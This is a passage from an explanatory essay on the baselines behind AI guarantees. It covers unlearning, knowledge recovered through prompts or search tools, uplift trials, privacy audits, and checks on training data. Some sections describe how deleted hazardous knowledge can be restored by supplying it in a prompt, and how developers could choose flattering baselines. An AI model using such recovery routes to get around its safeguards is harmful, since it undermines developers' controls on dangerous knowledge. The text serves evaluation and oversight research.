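Removal does not guarantee suppression because models generalise. A model trained without a certain phone number can still generate those digits. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, but it still produces a recognisable Mickey when prompted with "Mickey Mouse", probably because the training data includes people's own photographs, for example from Disney World. A developer could remove more data, but to be sure that a model can't generate Spiderman, it might have to remove comic books,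 spiders and the colours red and blue.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could reproduce word for word when given the first. They then deleted every exact occurrence of these passages from the training data and retrained from scratch. The retrained models still completed about 40 per cent of the passages. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1 per cent.

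Most of the 40 per cent therefore reflects how hard it is to find every copy. Many of the passages had near-duplicates in the data, and others, such as counting sequences, were predictable. But the researchers made a model complete chosen passages after fine-tuning it on data that contained only shorter fragments of them, so a search for long matches can't establish that a model has had no access to a text.

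In a copyright dispute, a company might retrain its model without the plaintiff's work and get the same output. The work may still have played a part in the original output, because copies or adaptations of it may remain in the data. Bogen and colleagues therefore call it tempting but incorrect to conclude that the work played no part. A plaintiff who shows that the output changes without the work has a somewhat better argument, but two models trained on identical data can also give different outputs.

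Suppression doesn't guarantee removal either. A filter that blocks images of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so the system still contains the information even if the image generator does not. Whether a law requires removal or suppression depends on its purpose. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to stop showing certain links in its search results, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. Someone who objects that a company used their data without consent needs removal, and may not care whether the model can still guess facts about them. Bogen and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators choose a goal and ask for reasonable efforts towards it, because neither method will be perfect.

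### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

Even a model that has truly lost a concept can regain it during a conversation. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has forgotten tigers but still knows about cats, size and stripes. If a user explains that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can then answer questions about tigers. The developer could prevent this by removing the concept of stripes as well, but the model would then be worse at reasoning about zebras.

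The same problem is more dangerous when the removed concept is a bomb instead of a tiger. If the developer removes every use of the word "bomb" but keeps ordinary chemistry, a user can describe a substance with the right properties and ask how to make it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even exact unlearning is not enough to control what a model does, and that developers also need to filter prompts and answers. They concede that filters also have limits, partly because an attacker can learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

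The original argument covers only dangerous or forbidden content, but Bogen and colleagues extend it to privacy. A model retrained without a patient's records may still have learned from similar patients, so a user who supplies the patient's age and address may get a correct guess about the patient's health.

*UnUnlearning* relies on illustrations, but O'Brien and colleagues later tested the idea on models they had trained on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. They generated 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, largely prevented this. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

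### Models with search tools

A model with a search engine can look up facts that were deleted from its weights. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with negative preference optimisation, a common deletion method. The targets were facts about famous people (RWKU) and the *Harry Potter* books (MUSE). Scores measure how well a model's answers match the ones it should have forgotten, so a lower score means more forgetting.

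| Test and model | Original | After deletion | Original with tools | After deletion, with tools | After extra training, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |
| MUSE, Qwen-3-4B | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 | 15.8 |
| MUSE, Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.7 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 32.9 | 22.4 |

With tools, two of the three models scored higher after deletion than the original models did without tools. The fairest baseline for a model with tools is the original model with the same tools. Against that baseline, deletion still lowered the scores by 6.0, 13.5 and 2.0 points, a smaller effect than it had without tools.

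The last column shows a partial remedy. Chen and colleagues trained the models in simulated searches, penalizing them for looking up or revealing the forgotten material. This helped in all three cases, but every score stayed higher than it was after deletion when the models had no tools. Chen and colleagues warn that the training may not carry over to unfamiliar tools, which matters because a developer of open-weight models can't control what tools others connect to them.

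The remedy also makes the model less like one that had never seen *Harry Potter*, which is the usual baseline for deletion. Such a model would have no reason to avoid looking the book up. Chen and colleagues accept that finding a public fact and citing its source is not always a failure. It is a failure only if the developer promised that the model would not disclose the fact at all, which retraining never guaranteed.

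### From knowledge to uplift

O'Brien and colleagues respond to the worry about search tools by arguing that if a search engine can supply the hazardous information, a person could search for it directly, so the model probably adds little. This argument replaces a baseline about models with one about people, and it is convincing when people can use the information as they find it.

Bogen and colleagues describe two cases where a model could provide substantial uplift without having learned the recipe for a toxic molecule in training. In the first, the user already has the recipe but doesn't understand it, and the model could explain the difficult steps. In the second, the user lacks only one reaction, which looks harmless by itself, and the model could supply it.

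The opposite also happened in the earlier study of novices at a computer, where models gave no measurable help with the virology task for which both groups had the relevant paper. Filtering the training data changes only what people achieve with the model, so it can't show how well they would do alone.

Comparisons with older models also leave a gap, because a new model that adds nothing to existing ones can still provide as much uplift over a world without AI as they do. If 40 per cent of people succeed without AI, that uplift can be up to 60 percentage points. For the company with five successive models, it reached 20 points.

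### The invented model again

The model from the first section answered 70 of 100 questions. With a tolerance of 5 points, it passes the comparison with a model retrained without the withdrawn document (a difference of 1 point) and the comparison of novices using it with novices using last year's model (3). It fails against a model retrained without the subject (40), against guessing (45) and against novices with only a search engine (25). We can't tell from its scores whether it satisfies differential privacy or near access-freeness, because both limit the probabilities of all possible models or outputs.

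Suppose the developer instead releases the version without the subject. It scores 30, so it matches its own baseline exactly and is just within 5 points of guessing. If a user pastes a textbook chapter into the prompt and the score rises to 64, the claim about what the model learned in training is still true, but it no longer describes what the user can get from the model.

The score of 30 also doesn't determine the uplift. Novices with a search engine scored 40. If they also had the filtered model, they might score 42, because it adds little to what they read, or 60, because it explains what they found. Only a trial could distinguish these cases.

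### Assumptions that close the gaps

Differential privacy can substitute for deleting a person's data if that data forms a single privacy unit, appears only once, and is the only data whose removal matters. Under the same conditions, it also limits copying of a work in the training data. Generating text from a trained model uses no further training data, so when δ = 0, the probability of any output, averaged over training runs, is at most e^ε times what it would be if the work had been left out. This satisfies near access-freeness with k = 1.44ε, or about 2.9 bits at ε = 2. The bound applies only to the average, so a particular trained model can exceed it.

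Deleting documents can substitute for removing knowledge if the retained data neither states the facts nor lets the model infer them, as it could infer from a description of Mount Fuji's crater that the mountain is a volcano. Liu doubts that anyone could list every passage relevant to a widely known fact. The condition is more plausible for the contents of a private letter that nobody has quoted.

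A model's lack of knowledge implies low uplift only if people can't supply the information themselves or the model doesn't help them use it. A developer who runs the model on its own servers can make the first condition more likely by filtering prompts and restricting tools. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage in this arrangement, since the developer could give only trusted users a database of the missing knowledge. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control after release.

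A comparison with existing models can replace an absolute limit if someone has separately shown that those models are safe enough. The EU Code adds roughly this assumption for reference models released since July 2025.

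## Which baselines a developer can manipulate

Developers usually choose the assumptions that connect one guarantee to another, and often only they have the evidence for those assumptions. A developer may therefore be able to get a reassuring result by picking a convenient baseline, or by describing an ordinary one loosely, without falsifying anything.

### Who chooses the baseline and who can check it

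| Baseline | Who chooses it | Who can observe it | Choice that favours the developer | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without one unit of data (differential privacy) | Developer | Nobody directly, because the proof covers all such models | A small unit, such as a text sequence instead of a person | The stated unit, the code if it is open, and leakage through an audit |
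| Retrained model (deletion) | Developer or benchmark designer | Developer, if it retrains at all | A distance measure that suits its method | The released model's behaviour, or a training log if the developer supplies one |
| Model without the latest group to leave (repeated deletion) | Developer | Nobody, unless someone simulates it | Treating related requests as independent | The dates and sizes of requests, if they are public |
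| Model without access to a work (copyright) | Developer | Developer | Overlooking copies and adaptations in the "safe" data | Whether the released model reproduces the work |
| Unfiltered counterpart (dangerous knowledge) | Developer | Developer, unless it releases both models | Defining the subject after seeing the results | The filter and both models, if they are public |
| Control arm (uplift) | Whoever runs the trial | Trial staff | A well-equipped control arm and a poorly used model | The plan and each arm's scores, if they are public |
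| World with existing models (safety frameworks) | Developer | Anyone for public models, hardly anyone for competitors' safeguards | Overrating a competitor's model | The competitor's public model |
| Legal baseline | Lawmakers, or the drafters of a code | Anyone who reads the text | A generous reading of words such as "similar" and "material" | The developer's reasoning, if an auditor or regulator has access |

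The fourth column lists manipulations that developers have an incentive to attempt, but there is much less evidence that they have done so. Researchers have documented errors in privacy software, privacy figures that assume a sampling method the developers did not use, and safety frameworks that became weaker without a clear explanation. None of these findings shows that developers intended to deceive.

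### Choices that favour the developer

A developer can report a smaller ε for the same training run by using the message instead of the person as the unit of privacy. This is one of the easier choices to detect, because any valid proof has to specify the unit. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes a test for claims of person-level privacy. If each person can contribute up to b records, the auditor inserts an artificial record at least b times and checks whether the model reveals it.

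The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of deletion methods. Dorna and colleagues scored eight deletion methods on forgetting, privacy and usefulness, then combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is very low. The last column gives the harmonic mean without the privacy score.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Rank on all three | Rank without privacy |
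|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1 | 6 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 2 | 5 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 3 | 7 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 8 | 1 |

When the privacy score is left out, the worst method becomes the best. A developer could leave it out in good faith, since calculating it requires a retrained model. Dorna and colleagues also gave each method 27 tuning trials and found that the rule for picking the best trial could significantly change the rankings.

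A developer can adjust a filter in a similar way, because someone has to decide which topics it covers. Suppose a filtered model answers 40 of 100 hazard questions correctly. The developer then decides that 15 of those 40 were really about general chemistry and removes them from the test. The score falls to 25 out of 85, or 29 per cent, which is close to guessing, although the model hasn't changed. Each reclassification might be defensible if the developer had made it before seeing the answers. The developer could show this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the filter and the test before training. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that reveals nothing useful about the contents but would change if anyone edited them.

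In an uplift trial, the developer can influence both arms. In an earlier invented example, 40 per cent of novices succeeded with a search engine and 65 per cent with a chatbot. If the control arm also gets a folder of well-chosen papers, its success rate might rise to 50 per cent. If the chatbot arm gets no practice and a model that often refuses, its rate might fall to 55 per cent. The uplift would then drop from 25 points to 5, and the developer could defend each decision as realistic. One warning sign is that the model scores much better alone than the people using it, as happened on most tests in the 2026 study of novices at a computer, because the trial is then partly measuring how well beginners use the model.

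A company can overrate a competitor's model by choosing favorable tests. Suppose the model is 5 points worse than the company's own, and the measured gap varies by chance across tests with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the company runs ten such tests, the competitor's best result will, on average, show its model about 3 points ahead. Outsiders can repeat the tests if the competitor's model is public, but they can do much less to check the company's view of the competitor's safeguards, or whether GovAI's conditions about switching between models hold.

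### Every record, a past date or an independent party

The limit in differential privacy applies to every possible record, so a developer can't demonstrate it only on records that the model happened to learn badly, as it could when demonstrating deletion on a forget set it chose. But the developer still chooses the unit of data that the limit covers and can declare some of the data public, and the proof applies only if the training code does what the proof assumes.

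Fixing the baseline at a past date stops later releases from moving it. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 would not become easier to pass if a competitor published a dangerous model in 2027. But somebody still has to estimate what a novice could have achieved in 2021, which nobody can now observe. Old measurements would help with later comparisons. For example, researchers can use the internet arm of the 2025 laboratory trial as a dated reference point if their participants and tasks are similar enough. A company can also change the baseline date when it revises its framework.

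An independent party with no product to sell can choose the participants, the tests and the scoring. But it still needs the developer to give it access to the training data, or to a version of the model without safeguards, and the developer may also be paying it. Computing power is another limit. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government that repeated every training run would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Most technical checks try to get some of the same assurance with less computing power.

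### Auditing a privacy claim

In a privacy audit, researchers play the part of the attacker. They run the training procedure many times, sometimes with a chosen record (a *canary*) and sometimes without it, and guess from the result which it was. Let α be the share of runs without the canary that they wrongly flag, and β the share of runs with it that they miss. A true claim of (ε, δ) limits how small these errors can be, so the errors imply a minimum for the real ε:

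ε ≥ ln((1 − β − δ) / α)

The same holds with α and β exchanged. If the auditors wrongly flag 1 per cent and miss 60 per cent, and δ is negligible, the real ε is at least ln(0.40 / 0.01), or about 3.7, so a claim of ε = 1 must be false. In practice, auditors use cautious upper estimates of both errors so that a run of lucky guesses does not lead them to reject a true claim.

As with the memorisation test on VaultGemma, a reassuring result does not confirm the claim, because a weak attack will give a low minimum even for a leaky model. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that audits with strong attacks have come within about 30 per cent of the proved bound in a range of settings, beginning with one in which the attacker controls the canary's effect on training. Repeating the training thousands of times is impossible for a large model, so some auditors plant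 many canaries in a single run. The single-run method in *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) recovers 63 to 84 per cent of the theoretical limit. It also detects implementation errors, such as doubling the number of training steps without recalibrating the noise. However, the auditor needs the developer's cooperation to observe the parameter adjustments during training.

A developer who reports a correct ε still has some control over how much the model leaks. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data*, training runs with different batch sizes, learning rates and numbers of steps can have the same ε and δ but leak significantly different amounts of information in practical attacks.

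### Batches that the proof did not assume

The clearest documented mismatch between a privacy claim and the actual training is in how developers form batches. The usual privacy proof assumes *Poisson sampling*, in which every record has a fixed, independent chance of entering each batch. An observer then can't be sure when the training used a record, or whether it did at all, and this uncertainty lets the developer add less noise. But many developers shuffle the dataset and cut it into equal batches because this is faster. Every record then appears exactly once in each pass, which removes some of the uncertainty the proof relies on.

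Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, showed that the gap between the two methods can be substantial. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, audited 101 combinations of settings from two published papers on private training and found a substantial gap in about two-thirds of them. The table shows the largest gap for each dataset.

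| Dataset | Claimed ε | Smallest ε consistent with the audit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places-365 (images) | 7.53 | 13.54 | 1.80 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 6.24 | 6.39 | 1.02 |
| SST-2 (text) | 3.00 | 9.80 | 3.27 |
| QNLI (text) | 3.00 | 10.60 | 3.53 |
| MNLI (text) | 3.00 | 12.73 | 4.25 |
| Persona-Chat (text) | 2.99 | 11.08 | 3.70 |

Because ε is an exponent, these ratios understate the difference. An attacker's odds can change by a factor of about 20 at ε = 3 and about 340,000 at ε = 12.73.

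These figures are for an attacker who controls the influence of every other record, and they come from a simplified version of the training procedure, not the original models. Ordinary users were probably much less exposed. With a weaker attacker and a claimed ε of 1, Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of at least 3.46 for batches of 100 but only 0.96 for batches of 1,000. The claims were still wrong as stated, because differential privacy is supposed to hold against any attacker.

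De and colleagues, who trained image classifiers, disclosed that they had shuffled the data but calculated ε as if they had used Poisson sampling. Li and co-authors, who trained language models, did the same but did not mention shuffling. Annamalai and colleagues discovered it by reading the public code, which used the default data loader of a popular software package. The default setting is a more likely explanation than deceit, but someone reading only the paper could not have found the problem.

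This kind of audit is feasible only for small models. Auditing one model took between 5.7 and 38.8 hours on four high-end graphics processors. In one experiment, 1,000 training runs were too few to refute the claimed (ε, δ), but 10,000 were enough. Preventing the mismatch may be easier than detecting it, because *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) provides a practical way to use Poisson sampling in large-scale training.

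### Errors in privacy software

Privacy guarantees are far easier to check with access to the code. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) ran privacy software on two neighbouring datasets using the same random numbers. If the software is correct, any step that should not depend on the private data gives identical results, and any step that adds noise receives inputs that differ by no more than the software's stated limit. They audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations.

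Some of the errors were simple. One program removed extreme values from the data but then calculated its result from the original version. Another could set the noise to zero. A third used the privacy budget twice on the same column and recorded it once, so a reported ε could be 2ε. In Opacus, a widely used library for private training, the size of the dataset leaked into the calculation, and a user had reported a similar issue more than two years earlier. Cebere and colleagues stopped auditing each implementation at the first error, so those implementations may contain more. They found no violations in several other libraries, including Google's and JAX Privacy.

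All these errors are in the implementation, not the choice of baseline, but they mislead readers in the same way, because the software does not satisfy the reported ε for the stated comparison.

### Checking what a model was trained on

Claims about deletion and filtering require evidence that certain data was absent. Choi and colleagues' method starts from a full training transcript, including the data, the code and regular checkpoints. It relies on their observation that language models fit data unusually well just after training on it, then gradually lose this advantage. If a checkpoint does not show this effect for the data that supposedly came just before it, the developer probably invented the checkpoint or skipped some of the data.

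The developer must also derive the starting parameters and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character in the data would then produce a completely different order, which would not match the checkpoints. This requirement is meant to block forgeries like those of Thudi and colleagues, in which a developer swaps records after training.

In tests on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the method exposed transcripts that joined two training runs, contained made-up checkpoints or left out declared data. The tests used 1 per cent of the data and about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training. They could not detect added data, because the auditor does not know what to look for. To catch additions, an auditor has to retrain parts of the run, which takes compute beyond the 1.3 per cent.

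The GPT-2 run had 18 segments between checkpoints. If the developer hid extra data in nine of them, an auditor who retrained three segments at random would hit at least one of the nine about 90 per cent of the time. If the data was in only one segment, the chance would be 17 per cent. A sudden jump in the parameters may reveal which segment to retrain, but Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. They say that the method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. The method is therefore much better suited to checking a claim that a developer removed a large subject than a claim that it removed one person's file. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that the researchers tested attacks only one at a time and only on language models.

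*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that reduces the auditor's work by recording a compact fingerprint of the model at every update. The system replays a random sample of updates to check that they followed the declared procedure. If each update had an independent 1 per cent chance of replay, a developer who cheated on 100 updates would escape detection about 37 per cent of the time, and one who cheated on a single update 99 per cent of the time. The fingerprints are designed to make such small changes harder to hide.

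The system can check whether a particular sample was in the training data, but detecting a false claim that a sample was withheld requires access to the data as well as the model. Its fast version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with a disguised program running on its own computers, which is a big assumption because the developer has a strong reason to cheat.

### Cryptographic proofs

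A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces an auditor that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a particular model produced an answer, proofs that each training step used the data and parameters the developer had committed to, and proofs that training had a certain property, such as added noise.

Proving every step of a large training run is still impractical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes per step for a small image network. At that speed, proving VaultGemma's 100,000 training steps would take almost three years, and each of those steps is far larger than the image network's. Proving that training was differentially private can take around 100 hours even for CIFAR-10.

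Newer systems need less computation because they prove less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only a small set of added parameters and leaves the base model fixed. *ZKPROV* (2025) proves that an answer comes from a model trained on an authorised dataset, and its test used 800 medical training examples. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the developer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses the test material, and the developer proves the model's score. This protocol proves nothing about the training data. The table includes the two methods from the previous section for comparison.

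| Method | What it is meant to establish | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | The model was trained on the declared data, apart from small additions | 1.3% of training compute, plus any retraining |
| Liu and Sharma | The recorded updates followed the declared procedure | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory, at 2 billion parameters |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Each fine-tuning step used the committed data | 17 to 31 seconds per step to prove, 0.2 seconds to check the final proof |
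| *ZKPROV* | An answer comes from a model trained on an authorised dataset | Under 1 second for one dataset |
| Liang and colleagues | A committed model gets a certain score on the auditor's material | 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, 131 seconds for 13 billion, counting only the main operations |

In Liang and colleagues' protocol, a developer commits to a model before seeing the test, so the developer can't adjust the model afterward. The developer can also use the protocol to prove that one committed model scores better than another, and so could prove the gap between a filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart without releasing either. This would not prove that the comparison was fair, because the developer could still weaken one of the models before committing to it.

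For deletion, *zkUnlearner* leaves proofs of approximate unlearning to future work, although approximate methods are the ones developers of large models are most likely to need. More generally, Cebere and colleagues point out that a zero-knowledge proof can show that a company ran the algorithm it described, but not that the algorithm provides the privacy the company claims. For example, even a perfect proof that a company trained with shuffled batches would not correct the wrong ε.

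### Why a membership test is not proof

People outside the company rarely have a transcript or a proof. A writer who suspects that a developer trained a model on their book may try a *membership inference attack*, which looks for signs that the model predicts the text unusually well. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this test can't be convincing, because the writer has no suitable baseline.

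To accuse the developer fairly, the author must show that the model would probably not behave this way if it had never seen the book. The test therefore needs a low false positive rate, meaning that a model trained on the same data without the book would rarely test positive. The author could estimate this rate by training many such models, but does not know what else was in the data and could not afford the training.

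Researchers have tried several substitutes for the missing models. One is to compare the book with texts published after the model's training ended, which can't have been in its training data. But newer texts mention newer events and may differ in style, so the model may predict them less well even if it was never trained on the book. Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this problem, but the test then doesn't cover older works, and the developer may have collected the relevant source long before the cutoff.

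Another substitute is an unpublished draft. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but on no part of the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because the published name appears across the web. A fair comparison would require a world in which she had published the other name and every article and review used it.

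The argument does not rule out all evidence. A publisher can hide a random nine-digit number in a web page's code before anyone collects the page, then compare the probability a model assigns to that number with the probabilities it assigns to the other numbers that could have been drawn. If the publisher makes an accusation only when the hidden number ranks in the top 1 per cent, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1 per cent, and the test requires no retraining. This works because the number was random and did not influence other pages. Authors can also *watermark* their text by slightly favouring certain words according to a secret key. The watermark can be detectable in a model even if only 5 per cent of its training text is watermarked.

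The same hidden number could test whether the developer later deleted the page. If the number still ranks near the top after the claimed deletion, the model has probably kept it, or another copy remained in the data. A middling rank would not prove that the deletion worked, because the model might never have learned the number well enough. Only someone who planted a number before training can use this test.

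Zhang and colleagues also accept the extraction of a long, distinctive passage as evidence, reasoning that a model would hardly ever produce it by chance. But models retrained by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues often completed passages without having seen an exact copy. Extraction is therefore good evidence that the model learned from the text in some form, but weaker evidence that the developer used a particular copy.

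### Plans, evaluators and published baselines

Pre-registration serves roughly the same purpose for an uplift trial as a cryptographic commitment does for a model. Before collecting any results, the researchers publish what resources the control arm will have, the main outcome and the planned analysis. In the 2025 laboratory trial, someone could make the uplift look small by quoting the main outcome, on which the model arm did slightly worse, or large by quoting cell growth among participants who attended regularly. Both results are correct, and only a plan written in advance can show that the choice between them did not depend on the results.

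Pre-registration lets critics object to an unfair comparison before the result is known, when neither side can tell whom a change would favour. A developer can still plan such a comparison. Unless it has to register every trial, it can also run several and publish only the most reassuring one.

The same principle applies to company frameworks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that, in risk management, an organisation usually sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses any particular risk. They warn that emerging practices for frontier AI often depart from established risk management.

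*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. A company that has not set such a limit can choose a baseline after seeing the results and still claim to have followed its policy. The scores measure written commitments, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse.

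Stelling and colleagues also found independent oversight largely absent from these documents, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Illinois's audits and the EU Code's independent testing may change this for some developers, but the Code exempts "similarly safe" models from outside evaluation, and those are exactly the cases where the developer's choice of baseline decides the outcome.

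Publishing the baseline would take less work than any of these checks, but *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that companies do so inconsistently. Stelling and colleagues add that some commitments weakened between versions without a clear justification. They recommend logging each change and the reason for it, since outsiders otherwise can't easily tell a sensible correction from a lowered standard.
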